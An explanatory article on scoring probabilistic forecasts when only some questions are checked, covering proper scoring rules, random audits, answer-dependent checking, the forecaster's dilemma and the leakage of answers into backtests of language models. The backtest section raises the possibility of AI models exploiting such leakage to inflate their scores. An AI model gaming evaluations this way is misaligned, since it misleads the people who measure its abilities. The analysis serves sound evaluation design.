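# Forecasters who can predict or influence which of their questions get resolved

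## Scoring forecasts when only some questions are ever checked

A probabilistic forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 70% chance of rain. To judge a forecaster's accuracy or pay for it, someone has to find out what actually happened. This is easy for tomorrow's rain but slow or expensive for many other questions, so whoever asks them can check only a few of the answers. One solution is to ask the forecaster many questions, check a few at random, and base the payment on those. A forecaster who cannot tell which questions will be checked has a reason to be honest on all of them. This arrangement can fail when the forecaster, whether a person, a firm or a trained AI model, can predict or influence which questions are checked.

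The US military research agency DARPA used this arrangement on a large scale to find out which published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up if someone repeated the study. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan to collect forecasts on about 3,000 findings between mid-2019 and mid-2020, some 300 a month, and replicate about 5% of them. In a call for participants, *You are invited to join Replication Markets*, Dreber (2019) told forecasters that an independent team would choose about 200 findings at random. A forecaster could therefore expect a check on roughly one finding in fifteen or twenty.

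A question *resolves* when someone establishes its answer and scores the forecast on it. A *check*, or audit, is any act that establishes the answer for this purpose, and a forecast's *check probability*, written a, is the chance that it will be checked. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster believes the event has probability p and reports r, and is honest when r = p.

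### Proper scoring rules

Some payment rules that look sensible don't reward honesty, even when the checker looks up every answer. Suppose the forecaster earns the probability it gave to whatever happened, so that a report of 80% earns 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it does not. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page on a forecasting website, applies this rule to the question of whether a fair die will show a six. The honest report is about 17%, which earns 0.72 on average. A report of 5% earns 0.80, and a report of 0% earns 0.83. If the forecaster believes the event has probability p and reports r, its expected payment is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). This is a straight line in r, so the forecaster does best by reporting 100% if it thinks the event more likely than not, and 0% if it thinks the event less likely than not.

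A scoring rule is *proper* if no report gives the forecaster a higher expected score than reporting the probability it believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting dishonestly, and to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. Brier's rule is still in everyday use. The *Brier score* is a penalty of (y − r)² for reporting r when the outcome is y, so lower is better. The *quadratic score* is the corresponding reward, 1 − (y − r)².

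To see that it is strictly proper, take a forecaster who believes p and reports r. With probability p the event happens and the reward is 1 − (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the reward is 1 − r². The expected reward is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise. So forecasters get the highest expected score by reporting their true belief p, and any other report lowers that score by the square of its distance from p. If someone believes 0.7 and reports 0.9, their expected score falls by 0.04.

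What remains after an honest report is the rest of the expression,

G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p),

the score that an honest forecaster expects. It equals 1 when the forecaster is certain either way, 0.91 at p = 0.9, 0.79 at p = 0.7, and reaches its lowest value, 0.75, at p = 0.5. An honest forecaster facing a coin flip therefore expects less than an honest forecaster facing a near-certainty, through no fault of its own.

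Other scoring rules share this dip in the middle. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when its expected-score curve G is strictly convex, meaning that it bends upwards everywhere. If a straight line is drawn touching G at the reported probability r, its height at p is the score that a forecaster who believes p expects from reporting r. Because G bends upwards, the line lies below it everywhere except at r, and for the quadratic score the gap at p is (r − p)².

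The floor at 0.5 is also a practical baseline. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier penalty of 0.25, or 1 − G(0.5), on each one, whatever the outcome. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (Tyner, August 2026) reports on a contest at the Center for Open Science in which teams built automated systems to predict whether research findings would replicate. None of the ten teams beat 0.25 in the first round, all fifteen did in the next, and eight of fifteen did in the last.

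### Why a random check is enough

Now let a lottery decide whether the checker looks at the answer. With probability a they do, and pay the quadratic score. Otherwise they pay a fixed sum c, the *default payment*, which may be zero. The forecaster expects

a[G(p) − (r − p)²] + (1 − a)c.

Once again r appears in only one place, and the best report is r = p for every a above zero. The default payment does not affect the choice, because the forecaster receives it regardless of its report. A misreport now lowers the expected payment by a(r − p)². With p = 0.7, r = 0.9 and a = 0.1, the reduction is 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004. If c is zero, the honest forecaster expects 0.079 and the exaggerator 0.075.

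The same argument applies to every strictly proper rule. As Waghmare and Ziegel note, multiplying a score by a positive constant, or adding an amount that does not depend on the forecast, does not change the best report. A lottery multiplies the score by a and adds (1 − a)c, so it does not change the best report either.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 schemes for getting honest answers to questions that nobody can verify. Most of them pay respondents according to how their answers relate to other people's, and Lehmann finds the evidence that they work sparse and weak. Lehmann concludes that a principal who has some chance of learning the truth can use ordinary proper scoring instead, even if verification is unlikely. Lehmann's example is a set of ten studies, of which perhaps one will be replicated.

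Teachers have used a version of this. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students who grade each other's essays. With a fixed probability, a teaching assistant also marks the essay, and the student grader's reward depends on how well the two grades agree. Otherwise the grader gets a constant reward. Honest grading is then the best policy whatever the other students do. Rewarding students for agreeing with one another doesn't guarantee this, because they can all grade on something easy to see, such as an essay's length, and agree perfectly. Wright and co-authors reported in 2015 that a similar spot-check design worked well over three years of a large class.

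### What rare checks weaken

The lottery preserves the direction of the incentive, but 0.004 is not much of a reason to do anything. Most forecasters care about something besides their score. Suppose a consultant gains a little from sounding confident, an amount b times the reported probability. The consultant now maximizes br − a(r − p)², and the best report is

r = p + b/(2a),

as long as that does not exceed 1. Take b = 0.02 and p = 0.7. If the client checks every forecast, the consultant says 0.71, and hardly anyone would notice. At a = 0.1 the consultant says 0.80, and at a = 0.05, about DARPA's rate, 0.90. The outside motive is the same size throughout. Halving the check rate doubles the distortion it produces.

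So the proof that any positive check rate is enough assumes that forecasters care only about their score and already have a belief to report. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, make a similar point about paid data labellers: any positive check rate would sustain careful work if it took no effort, but when it does take effort, labellers need a large enough reward. They also suggest raising the payment as the check rate falls. Paying ten times the score at a = 0.1 brings the expected penalty for the 0.2 exaggeration back to 0.04. Dividing by a in this way matters more when check probabilities vary with the report. The payment can rise only as far as the budget allows, or as far as anyone would believe the checker will pay.

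The proof also assumes *risk neutrality*, meaning that the forecaster cares about its average payment but not the spread around it. Lehmann notes that honesty is the dominant strategy under strictly proper scoring only for risk-neutral forecasters. A cautious forecaster shades its report towards 0.5, where the two possible payments are closer together. If the value it places on money rises with the square root of the amount, and the quadratic score is all it stands to earn from a check, then it reports about 0.65 when it believes 0.7. Rare checks do not increase this shading. The factor a still multiplies every part of the expected value that depends on r, so the forecaster reports 0.65 whether the checker looks every time or one time in ten. One fix is to pay in tickets for a single fixed prize, with the score setting the number of tickets. The forecaster then either wins the prize or doesn't,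 so if it maximizes expected utility, it wants as many tickets as it can get, on average.

Contests with prizes have the opposite effect. If only the top few get paid, a middling forecaster gains from a wider spread of possible scores, and Xu and colleagues warn that winner-take-all payment can tempt people into strategic reports for this reason. In the opening survey for SCORE, the organizers computed a score designed to make honesty optimal but awarded $960 by rank: $80 to each of the top six, $40 to each of the next six and $20 to each of the twelve after that. The forecasts that maximized a person's expected score would therefore not necessarily maximize their expected prize. Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of a forecaster's total score. It acknowledges that forecasters with totals near zero might gain slightly by exaggerating, but considers the effect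 small enough to ignore.

### The independence condition

For Lehmann's ten studies, it is not enough to assume that somebody will replicate at least one. If everyone knows which one, the forecaster has no stake in the other nine. The proof also moves *a* outside the bracket, which requires *a* to be constant. It is not constant if the replicators pick the study that looks shakiest or the one the forecaster criticized most harshly.

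The exact requirement is this. Let I stand for everything the forecaster knows when it reports, and d for anything else it does. The *independence condition* holds if

Pr(check | I, y, r, d) = a

for both answers y, every report r and every course of action d open to the forecaster. In words: given what the forecaster knows when reporting, the check probability is the same whatever the answer is and whatever the forecaster reports or does. The incentive also needs a to be above zero in the light of that same knowledge. The condition does not require one rate for all questions. A checker may look at cheap questions half the time and at expensive ones 1% of the time, and honesty remains optimal on both, with a much weaker incentive on the expensive ones.

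The condition applies to partial weights as well as to all-or-nothing checks. Metaculus scores a forecast for every moment it stands and then averages over time. The question "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes early but No only at the end. If the site averaged over only the days before resolution, the early days would carry more weight if the question resolved Yes, and forecasters could improve their score by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. Metaculus therefore keeps the remaining days in the average with a score of zero, so each day's weight is fixed in advance.

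Random sampling by someone the forecaster cannot reach, as in DARPA's plan, goes a long way towards meeting the condition. It can still go wrong in five ways:

- **Dependence on the answer.** The checker is more likely to establish the answer if it is one thing than if it is the other, as when a firm asks an analyst for its risk of bankruptcy and can pay for the forecast only if it survives.
- **Foresight.** The forecaster can tell before reporting that a check on this particular question is coming, or that none is.
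- **Choice of questions.** The forecaster decides which questions to answer and picks those on which it expects to score well.
- **Dependence on the report.** The forecast itself raises or lowers the chance of a check, as when an alarming number sets off an investigation.
- **Action on the resolution.** The forecaster does something that changes whether the question resolves, or how.

Even in a well-run project, it can be hard to tell whether the answer to a question affected its chance of being checked. In the last round of the contest that Tyner describes, teams submitted predictions on 46 findings, and the organizers scored the 41 for which a replication was complete. Leaving out the other five is harmless if their replications stalled for reasons unrelated to the answers. But if studies that are hard to repeat also tend not to hold up, then which findings were checked depended on the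 answers, even though nobody intended this.

Dependence on the answer, foresight and choice of questions require only *knowledge* on the forecaster's part, while dependence on the report and action on the resolution give it *influence*. We can test for influence by imagining that the forecaster answered the same list of questions with random numbers and could do nothing else. If the same questions would still resolve in the same way, the forecaster had no influence over them, however well it had predicted what the checker would do. Choice of questions requires only knowledge, even though declining to answer is an action, because it gives the forecaster no power over the checker or the event. The forecaster needs only to know where its own prospects are good.

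A forecaster may prefer that a question be checked or left unchecked, but this preference can affect its report only if it can influence the lottery. Suppose the default payment is 0.9. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects an honest answer to earn 0.79 if checked, which is 0.11 less than the default, so it prefers not to be checked. That gap is nearly three times what it would expect to lose by reporting 0.9 if a check were certain. At p = 0.5 the gap widens to 0.15. At p = 0.95 an honest forecaster expects 0.9525 from a check, so it prefers to be checked.

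## When being checked depends on the answer

A forecaster with no influence over the checker can still have a reason to misreport if the checker is more likely to learn one answer than the other. Suppose a hospital asks a doctor how likely each discharged patient is to relapse, and pays a quadratic score whenever it learns the outcome. Half of the patients who relapse come back to the same hospital, but the hospital contacts only one in ten of those who stay well. The doctor can't tell or influence which patients the hospital will hear from, but knows that it is five times as likely to learn the outcome for a patient who relapses as for one who stays well.

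### The best report

Let a₁ be the check probability if the event happens and a₀ the check probability if it does not, so that a₁ = 0.5 and a₀ = 0.1 for the doctor. The independence condition requires the two to be equal. When they differ, a forecaster who believes p and reports r expects

p·a₁[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)·a₀[1 − r²],

plus an amount for the default payment that does not depend on r. The first term rises with r and the second falls. The gain from raising r a little further equals the loss where p·a₁(1 − r) = (1 − p)·a₀·r, so the best report is

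r* = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

For a patient with a 30% risk of relapse, the doctor scores best by reporting 68%. Out of 1,000 such patients, 300 relapse, and 150 of those come back. The other 700 stay well, and the hospital contacts 70 of them. The hospital therefore learns 220 outcomes, and 150 of them (68%) are relapses. The doctor's score depends only on those 220 patients, and 68% is the right forecast for them. In general, the best report, r*, is the probability of the event given that a check takes place.

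The formula holds for every strictly proper rule, because the expected score is always the overall chance of a check multiplied by what someone who really believed r* would expect. It is easiest to use in the form of odds:

r*/(1 − r*) = [p/(1 − p)] × (a₁/a₀).

The doctor's odds of 3 to 7 become 15 to 7. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so rates of 5% and 1% distort the report as much as rates of 50% and 10%. Paying the doctor more doesn't help, because it makes the exaggeration more profitable, whereas a larger payment can outweigh a consultant's taste for sounding confident. Honesty costs the doctor about 0.032 per patient, or 0.32 if the hospital pays ten times the score.

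### Judging forecasts after a disaster

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give the version for forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's inflation. They credit it to Gneiting and Ranjan's *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (2011). Suppose the forecaster's beliefs follow a density g, a curve that shows how probability spreads over the possible values, and the score for an outcome y counts with weight w(y). The best density to report is

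f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz.

The forecaster multiplies the believed probability of each outcome by that outcome's weight, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. With two outcomes, weighted a₁ and a₀, this gives r*.

The *forecaster's dilemma* arises when people evaluate forecasts only after something extreme happens. In 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, and six scientists and a government official went on trial for failing to warn the public. A court convicted all seven of manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. Seismologists who overstate the danger before a quiet year are not put on trial, so those who care only about how they will look after an earthquake should always predict one.

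Lerch and colleagues show the effect in a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster can know, μ, and unpredictable noise with a variance of 2/3. Outcomes as a whole have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The perfect forecast is μ, the uninformed forecast is always 0, and an "extremist" who knows μ deliberately adds 2.5 to it. These are the mean squared errors over 10,000 draws:

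| Forecast | All cases | Outcomes above 1.64 only (the top 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Across all cases, the extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's, but on the extreme cases it is smaller. Outcomes in the top 5% average about 2.06, but μ averages only about 0.69 in those cases, and the rest is noise. The perfect forecast therefore falls short by about 1.4, while the extremist overshoots by about 1.1. The reversal disappears when there is little noise, because someone who knows μ can then predict most of the extremes.

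Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes a milder version of this problem in supermarkets. Even if a shop's sales forecasts are right on average, they will have been too high for every item that sold nothing that day, since nobody can forecast negative sales. Tichy advises grouping items by their forecast, rather than by how much they sold, and comparing each group's average sales with that forecast. This works for a supermarket because the till records every sale, but it would not work for the hospital. Among patients whom an honest doctor gave a 30% risk, 68% of the known outcomes would be relapses, so the doctor would look far too optimistic.

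### An expert paid only if the firm survives

Lehmann gives an example in which one of the rates is zero. A manager asks an expert how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay at the end of the quarter. If the firm goes bankrupt, the expert doesn't expect to be paid. So a₁ = 0, and r* = 0 unless the expert is certain of bankruptcy. An expert who thinks the risk is 1% and another who thinks it is 60% both do best to report zero risk, so the manager cannot tell them apart.

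It's easy to find out whether a firm has gone bankrupt, but if it has, the expert doesn't get paid. So a₁ here has to mean the chance of a check that leads to a payment the expert can use. Lehmann notes the same difficulty with pandemics, since experts asked about the risk of a global catastrophe won't be very interested in rewards that arrive after it.

The incentive can also favor overstating a risk. Tichy describes a commentator who predicts a financial crisis for next year. If the crisis comes, the commentator gets television interviews and book sales, but if the economy does well, nobody remembers the prediction. For this commentator a₀ is close to zero, so the best forecast is that a crash is certain. A firm that consulted both kinds of expert might hear from one that there was no danger and from the other that collapse was certain, and it would learn nothing about the risk from either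 forecast.

### Questions that can resolve Yes early

The way a forecasting site calculates scores can give questions unequal weights, even if the site eventually scores every question. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) examined the scoring rule that Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, two public forecasting sites, used at the time. The sites averaged a forecaster's Brier penalty over the time a question was open. If the question resolved early, the average covered only the days until then.

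Their proof that this rule is improper uses a question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks. Otherwise it resolves No after a year. The forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and then, if nothing has happened, switches to 0. If the answer is Yes, those two weeks make up the question's whole life, and the penalty is (1 − r)². If the answer is No, they are two weeks out of 52, and the penalty is (2/52)r². This is the same problem as the doctor's, with a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 2/52:

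r* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 0.74.

Odds of 1 to 9 have become 26 to 9. Reporting 74% instead of 10% cuts the forecaster's expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026.

Sempere and Lawsen add that on the first day of a two-year question, someone who believes 1% should report 99.86%, but their own formula gives 88%. The formula is t/(t + i), where t is the forecaster's belief and i is the first interval's share of the question's life multiplied by the chance of a No. Here t is 0.01 and i is 0.99/730; they mistakenly entered t as 1. A rule that turns a 1% belief into an 88% report is still a bad rule, and their more general claim holds, since r* approaches 100% as the first interval gets shorter.

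The effect on real forecasts is less clear. Sempere and Lawsen show one question from Good Judgment Open, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, where the crowd's forecast started too high and then fell, roughly as one would expect from the incentive. They doubt that forecasters did this on purpose. Forecasters may have learned it from their scores. One question is weak evidence, but Good Judgment, the company that runs the site, told them that it already knew about the problem. The company had raised the problem during a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants voted to keep the scoring rule. Good Judgment's in-house platform uses a proper scoring rule.

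The rule may also have exaggerated the benefits of *extremizing*, a popular way of combining forecasts that pushes the average of many people's forecasts further towards 0% or 100%. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening during the first half of a question's life and no chance after that. Then a₀ = 1/2, so r* is 75%. Moving the forecast from 60% to 75% lowers the expected penalty under the sites' rule from 0.168 to 0.150, but would raise the ordinary Brier penalty from 0.240 to 0.263. Sempere and Lawsen warn that some published findings in favour of extremizing might not hold under a proper rule, but they guess that the effect is small.

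Metaculus' fixed weights correct this. The first two weeks then count as 2/52 of the score whichever way the question resolves, so a₁ = a₀ and the best report is 10% again. A question is worth fewer points when it resolves early, which often surprises new users.

Fixed weights can't help if the forecaster cares less about later scores. One of the top 1% of forecasters on CSET-Foretell commented on a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook by January 2025. A Yes would bring a lot of points. A No wouldn't be scored for years, and the forecaster gave that score almost no weight, regardless of how the site weighted it: "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then."

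*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that ordinary impatience produces a milder version of this effect. Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three series against Bob. If they are evenly matched, she has a 50% chance of winning the series in the second game and a 25% chance of winning it in the third. Bob can win only in the third, also with a 25% chance. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether Alice will win the series, and values payment after the second game 10% more than payment after the third. Yes then has a weight of 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.25 = 0.8 and No has a weight of 0.25, so the best report is 0.8/1.05, or 76%, instead of 75%. If the question is whether Bob will win, the best report is 24% instead of 25%.

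A percentage point is not much, but some questions stay open for years. Hoga and Lehmann find strong evidence in Metaculus tournament data that people adjust their forecasts in this way. They conclude that existing forecasts probably overstate the chance that unscheduled events, such as wars and volcanic eruptions, will happen soon.

### Backtests of language models

Developers often test a language model's forecasting on questions whose answers they already know, because waiting for new ones to resolve takes months or years. In such a *backtest*, the model has to answer as if from an earlier date. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that the choice of questions can give the answers away. They imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether we will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it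 must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know yet that it was no. In their real example, someone in 2021 could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a tester can grade the question in 2025, the answer must be no.

In the traveller's question, a₀ = 0 and r* is 100%, however unlikely alien life seemed beforehand. In the Queen's, a₁ = 0 and r* is 0%. The doctor, by contrast, reports 68% while believing 30%, because the check has not happened yet and may never happen. In a backtest, the question's presence is evidence that it has resolved. A model that knows roughly when the test takes place can take this into account, and its extreme forecast is then both honest and correct. But the tester wanted to measure what could be forecast at the earlier date, and nobody could have made this forecast then.

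Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in another. One such question was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. They show that the scores can't rule out models exploiting this, but not that any model did.

Questions written afterwards from news stories have a similar flaw, since newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset built this way includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would think to ask this unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this dataset. Without any documents to consult, it got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, where guessing would get 50%.

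The same selection affects the records of human forecasters. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, collected 2,018 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had resolved by August 2024. For 35 of them, the scheduled date was still in the future, so they were included only because the event had happened early. Including these questions, 1.7% of the total, raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. This made forecasters look more inclined to underestimate the chance of an event than they were.

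Lehmann's remedy is to keep only the questions whose scheduled date has passed, and Paleka and colleagues likewise recommend using only questions for which the tester could have confirmed every possible answer. This discards valid resolutions and can require a long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in California over the next 30 years, and by this standard nobody can grade them until 2038. Lehmann suggests asking for a probability for each year instead. An evaluator could then score every year up to the present, including those without a large earthquake.

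Even when questions are chosen by date, a model may have read about the outcome during training. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, prove that one cannot tell from backtest scores alone how much this other kind of leakage has inflated them. The usual warning sign is that a model does better on older questions, but four of the five leading models they tested showed this pattern even on questions that resolved after the models' training data ended.

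### Recovering the belief

If the checker knows a₁ and a₀, and both are above zero, it can run the formula backwards:

p = r·a₀ / (r·a₀ + (1 − r)·a₁).

The hospital receives a report of 68% and converts it back to 30%. To do this, it needs to know what rates the doctor had in mind, which may not be the true ones. A doctor who thinks relapses are only three times as likely to come to light will report 56%, and a hospital that divides the odds by five will read this as 20%. The hospital also needs to know that the doctor is exaggerating, because the same conversion turns an honest 30% into 8%.

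Removing the incentive is safer. The hospital could divide each score by the probability that a case with that outcome gets checked, which is a version of inverse-probability payment. Or it could randomly ignore four out of five of the relapses it hears about, so that both outcomes count one time in ten. The doctor's best report is then 30%, and the hospital can use it without adjustment.

All of this becomes fragile as one of the rates gets close to zero. With a₁ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, forecasters who believe 10% and 20% do best to report 99.1% and 99.6%. On a site that accepts only whole percentages, as Good Judgment Open did, these become 99% and 100%, which the formula converts back to 9% and 100%.

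*Proper weighted scoring rules* let an evaluator concentrate on extreme outcomes without setting off the forecaster's dilemma. Gneiting and Ranjan's version puts the weight on thresholds instead of outcomes. Every threshold z defines a yes-or-no question, namely whether the outcome will be z or less. The forecaster gets a Brier penalty on each of these questions, and the ones in the region of interest count for more:

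∫ w(z)(F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) doesn't depend on the outcome, so an honest forecast still has the lowest expected penalty. When Lerch and colleagues counted only thresholds above 1.64 in their simulation, the perfect forecast had a penalty of 0.018 and the extremist's had 0.575.

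But they computed that penalty for every case, including the unremarkable ones. Weighted rules help an evaluator who knows all the outcomes and cares more about some of them, but they don't supply outcomes that nobody looked up. For a yes-or-no event, only one threshold matters, and the rule above is the Brier score multiplied by a constant.

Other weighted rules depend only on the shape of the forecast within the region of interest. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) shows that such a rule determines the forecast there only up to a constant factor, and that adding a second score, for the total probability of the region, determines the factor. If the region consists of the single answer "no", it has no shape to score, so only the second score can distinguish one forecast from another. The checker has to know whether the answer was yes to compute that score.

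A more promising idea is to treat "unresolved" as a possible outcome. Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients leave a study before the event being forecast has happened. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, turn the forecast of the event into a forecast of what the researchers will observe, and score that. The doctor would give three probabilities for the patient with a 30% risk: 15% that the hospital learns of a relapse, 7% that it learns the patient is well, and 78% that it learns nothing. The hospital scores this forecast with a strictly proper rule that covers all three outcomes. The doctor then does best by reporting these probabilities honestly, and a hospital that knows a₁ = 0.5 can divide 15% by 0.5 to get 30%.

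Jonkers and colleagues prove that such a score is strict only for what the researchers can observe, so it recovers the underlying belief only as far as the process of observation reveals it. They also assume, for patients who leave at unpredictable times, that the time of leaving carries no information about when the event would have happened, given what the researchers already know about the patient.

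Now suppose that the hospital never contacts patients who stay well, so that a₀ = 0. Whatever score S it pays for a relapse, the doctor expects

p·a₁·S(r, 1),

plus a default payment that does not depend on r. The belief p only scales this amount up or down, so the same report is best for every p above zero. It contains nothing for the inverted formula to recover. Weighting the score multiplies it by one more constant.

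Scoring "unresolved" works better, but it doesn't always reveal p. The doctor will honestly report the chance that the hospital learns of a relapse, which is p·a₁. If this is 15%, p could be 30% with half of the relapses coming to light, or 15% with all of them coming to light. The hospital can work out p if it knows a₁, but otherwise it can't, no matter how many patients it has.

The firm facing bankruptcy has the opposite difficulty. It knows the rate, because it will certainly pay if it survives. "Unresolved" can only mean bankrupt, but a bankrupt firm has no money to pay the score. The firm could get round this by paying part of the score in advance. When the expert reports r, the firm immediately pays 1 − (1 − r)², which is the quadratic score for a bankruptcy. If it survives the quarter, it adds 1 − 2r, which brings the total to 1 − r², the score for survival. An expert who believes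 the risk is 20% gets 0.36 immediately and 0.60 more if the firm survives, and has no reason to report anything else. For reports above 50%, the second amount is negative, so the firm would have to trust the expert to return some of the money if it survives.

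## When the forecaster can tell in advance what will be checked

Suppose the hospital stops waiting for patients to come back and sends a nurse to visit some of them. Half the patients live in the city, and the nurse visits a randomly chosen fifth of those. The nurse never visits the other half, who live in the countryside, so the hospital learns the outcome for 10% of its patients. Within the city, someone who relapses is as likely to get a visit as someone who stays well. But the doctor can see each patient's address before making a forecast, and so knows that the hospital will never learn the outcomes of patients in the countryside.

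Let s be what the forecaster can see beforehand, here the address, and let a(s) be the probability of a check given s. The doctor's expected payment is the same as in a simple lottery with a(s) in place of a, so the best report is still r = p wherever a(s) is above zero. City patients might relapse more often than country patients, but the doctor's belief p already accounts for that.

For a patient in the countryside, a(s) is zero and the doctor gets the default payment regardless of the report, so even the slightest outside motive determines what the doctor reports. If every forecast had a 10% chance of being checked, the consultant who gains a little from sounding confident would report 80% for a 70% belief. If the consultant knows that half of the forecasts have a 20% chance of being checked and the other half have no chance, the same belief leads to a report of 75% on the first half and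 100% on the second. The average check rate is 10% in both cases, so a client who knows only the average can't tell how far to trust any particular forecast.

### Paying for research

The doctor may also have to work to make a good forecast. Suppose the doctor would put a patient's risk at 50% after a quick look, but at either 28% or 72%, with equal chances, after reading the full medical record. By the formula for G, reading the record raises the expected score from 0.75 to 0.80. The doctor gets that gain of 0.05 only if the hospital checks, so the doctor reads the record when a × 0.05 outweighs the effort of reading it.

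If the effort of reading a record is equivalent to a loss of 0.004, a uniform 10% chance of a check gets the doctor to read every record, because the expected gain from reading each one is 0.005. If the doctor knows that all the checks will be in the city, the expected gain is 0.010 there and zero in the countryside, so the doctor reads only the city records, which are half of the total.

If the effort of reading doubles to 0.008, the uniform rate no longer motivates any reading, but the known split still gets the doctor to read the city half. The hospital could do slightly better with the same number of visits by spreading them over more patients. The doctor needs a check probability of just over 16% to make reading worthwhile, and the hospital has enough visits to provide that for nearly five-eighths of the patients.

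Concentrating the visits works only if the doctor knows where they will be. If the nurse secretly tossed a coin to choose between the city and the countryside, the doctor would think every patient had a 10% chance of a visit and, with the effort of reading set at 0.008, would read nothing. So in this example the hospital should announce where it will look if reading takes a lot of effort, and keep quiet if it takes little.

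Lazear (2006) makes this argument about school exams in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Many teachers worry that high-stakes tests lead pupils to study only what will be on the exam. Lazear compares the problem with deterring drivers from speeding, and shows that the best policy depends on how hard learning is and how expensive monitoring is. Pupils who find learning hard need concentrated incentives, so the school should tell them exactly what the exam requires. They will then learn that material, whereas they might learn nothing if the exam could cover anything.

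### Random crackdowns

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) works out how police should divide their checks when they can't check everyone. In its opening example, 50 out of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other 50 would commit one unless they were certain of getting caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two kinds apart. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 potential offenders offend. If they check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, and people know this, only the blue-eyed potential offenders offend. The crime rate falls from 50% to 25%. Eye colour has nothing to do with crime here, but the police can use it to divide people because everyone can see it and nobody can easily change it.

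The same reasoning applies to the doctor's records. Let F(x) be the share of records that take less than x effort to read. At a check rate a, the doctor leaves a share 1 − F(0.05a) unread, which forms a curve when plotted against a. If the hospital splits its patients between two known rates, the overall unread share lies on the straight line between the points for those rates. Splitting therefore reduces the unread share wherever such a line passes below the curve. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the checker never needs more than two rates, and that one uniform rate is best if the curve bends upwards everywhere.

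They also point out that Lazear considers only splits in which the lower rate is zero, which is usually wasteful. To see why, suppose half of the records cost 0.001 to read and half cost 0.008, and the hospital doesn't know which are which. The doctor reads a cheap record at any check rate above 2%, and an expensive one at any rate above 16%. These three policies use the same number of visits (the rates of 2% and 16% have to be very slightly higher to tip the doctor into reading):

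| Policy | Share of records read |
|---|---|
| 10% for everyone | 50% |
| 16% for five-eighths of patients, 0% for the rest | 62.5% |
| 16% for four-sevenths of patients, 2% for the rest | 79% |

Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders were already doing something similar. They announced in newspapers, on the radio and online which stretch of highway they would watch and during which six hours. They hid the radar so that drivers couldn't slow down just for the machine. They also fixed the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it fairly mechanically, so the announcements weren't a response to bad driving. Using records from 2000 to 2003, Eeckhout and colleagues estimated that a driver had a 20–24% chance of being on camera during an announced control and a 1–2% chance otherwise.

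After allowing for traffic, visibility and the time of week and year, Eeckhout and colleagues found that announcements cut the share of drivers who were speeding by 5–16% on one highway and 8–10% on another. On a third, shorter road the estimates were 2–4%, too small to distinguish from no effect. These are modest responses to a check rate more than ten times higher. They also don't show whether the split beat a uniform rate, because that depends on the shape of the curve between the two rates, where there are no data. Eeckhout and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test that shape directly. They offer indirect evidence that when the police got a bigger budget for tickets in 2002, the police announced many more controls but kept the two monitoring rates about the same, as the theory predicts.

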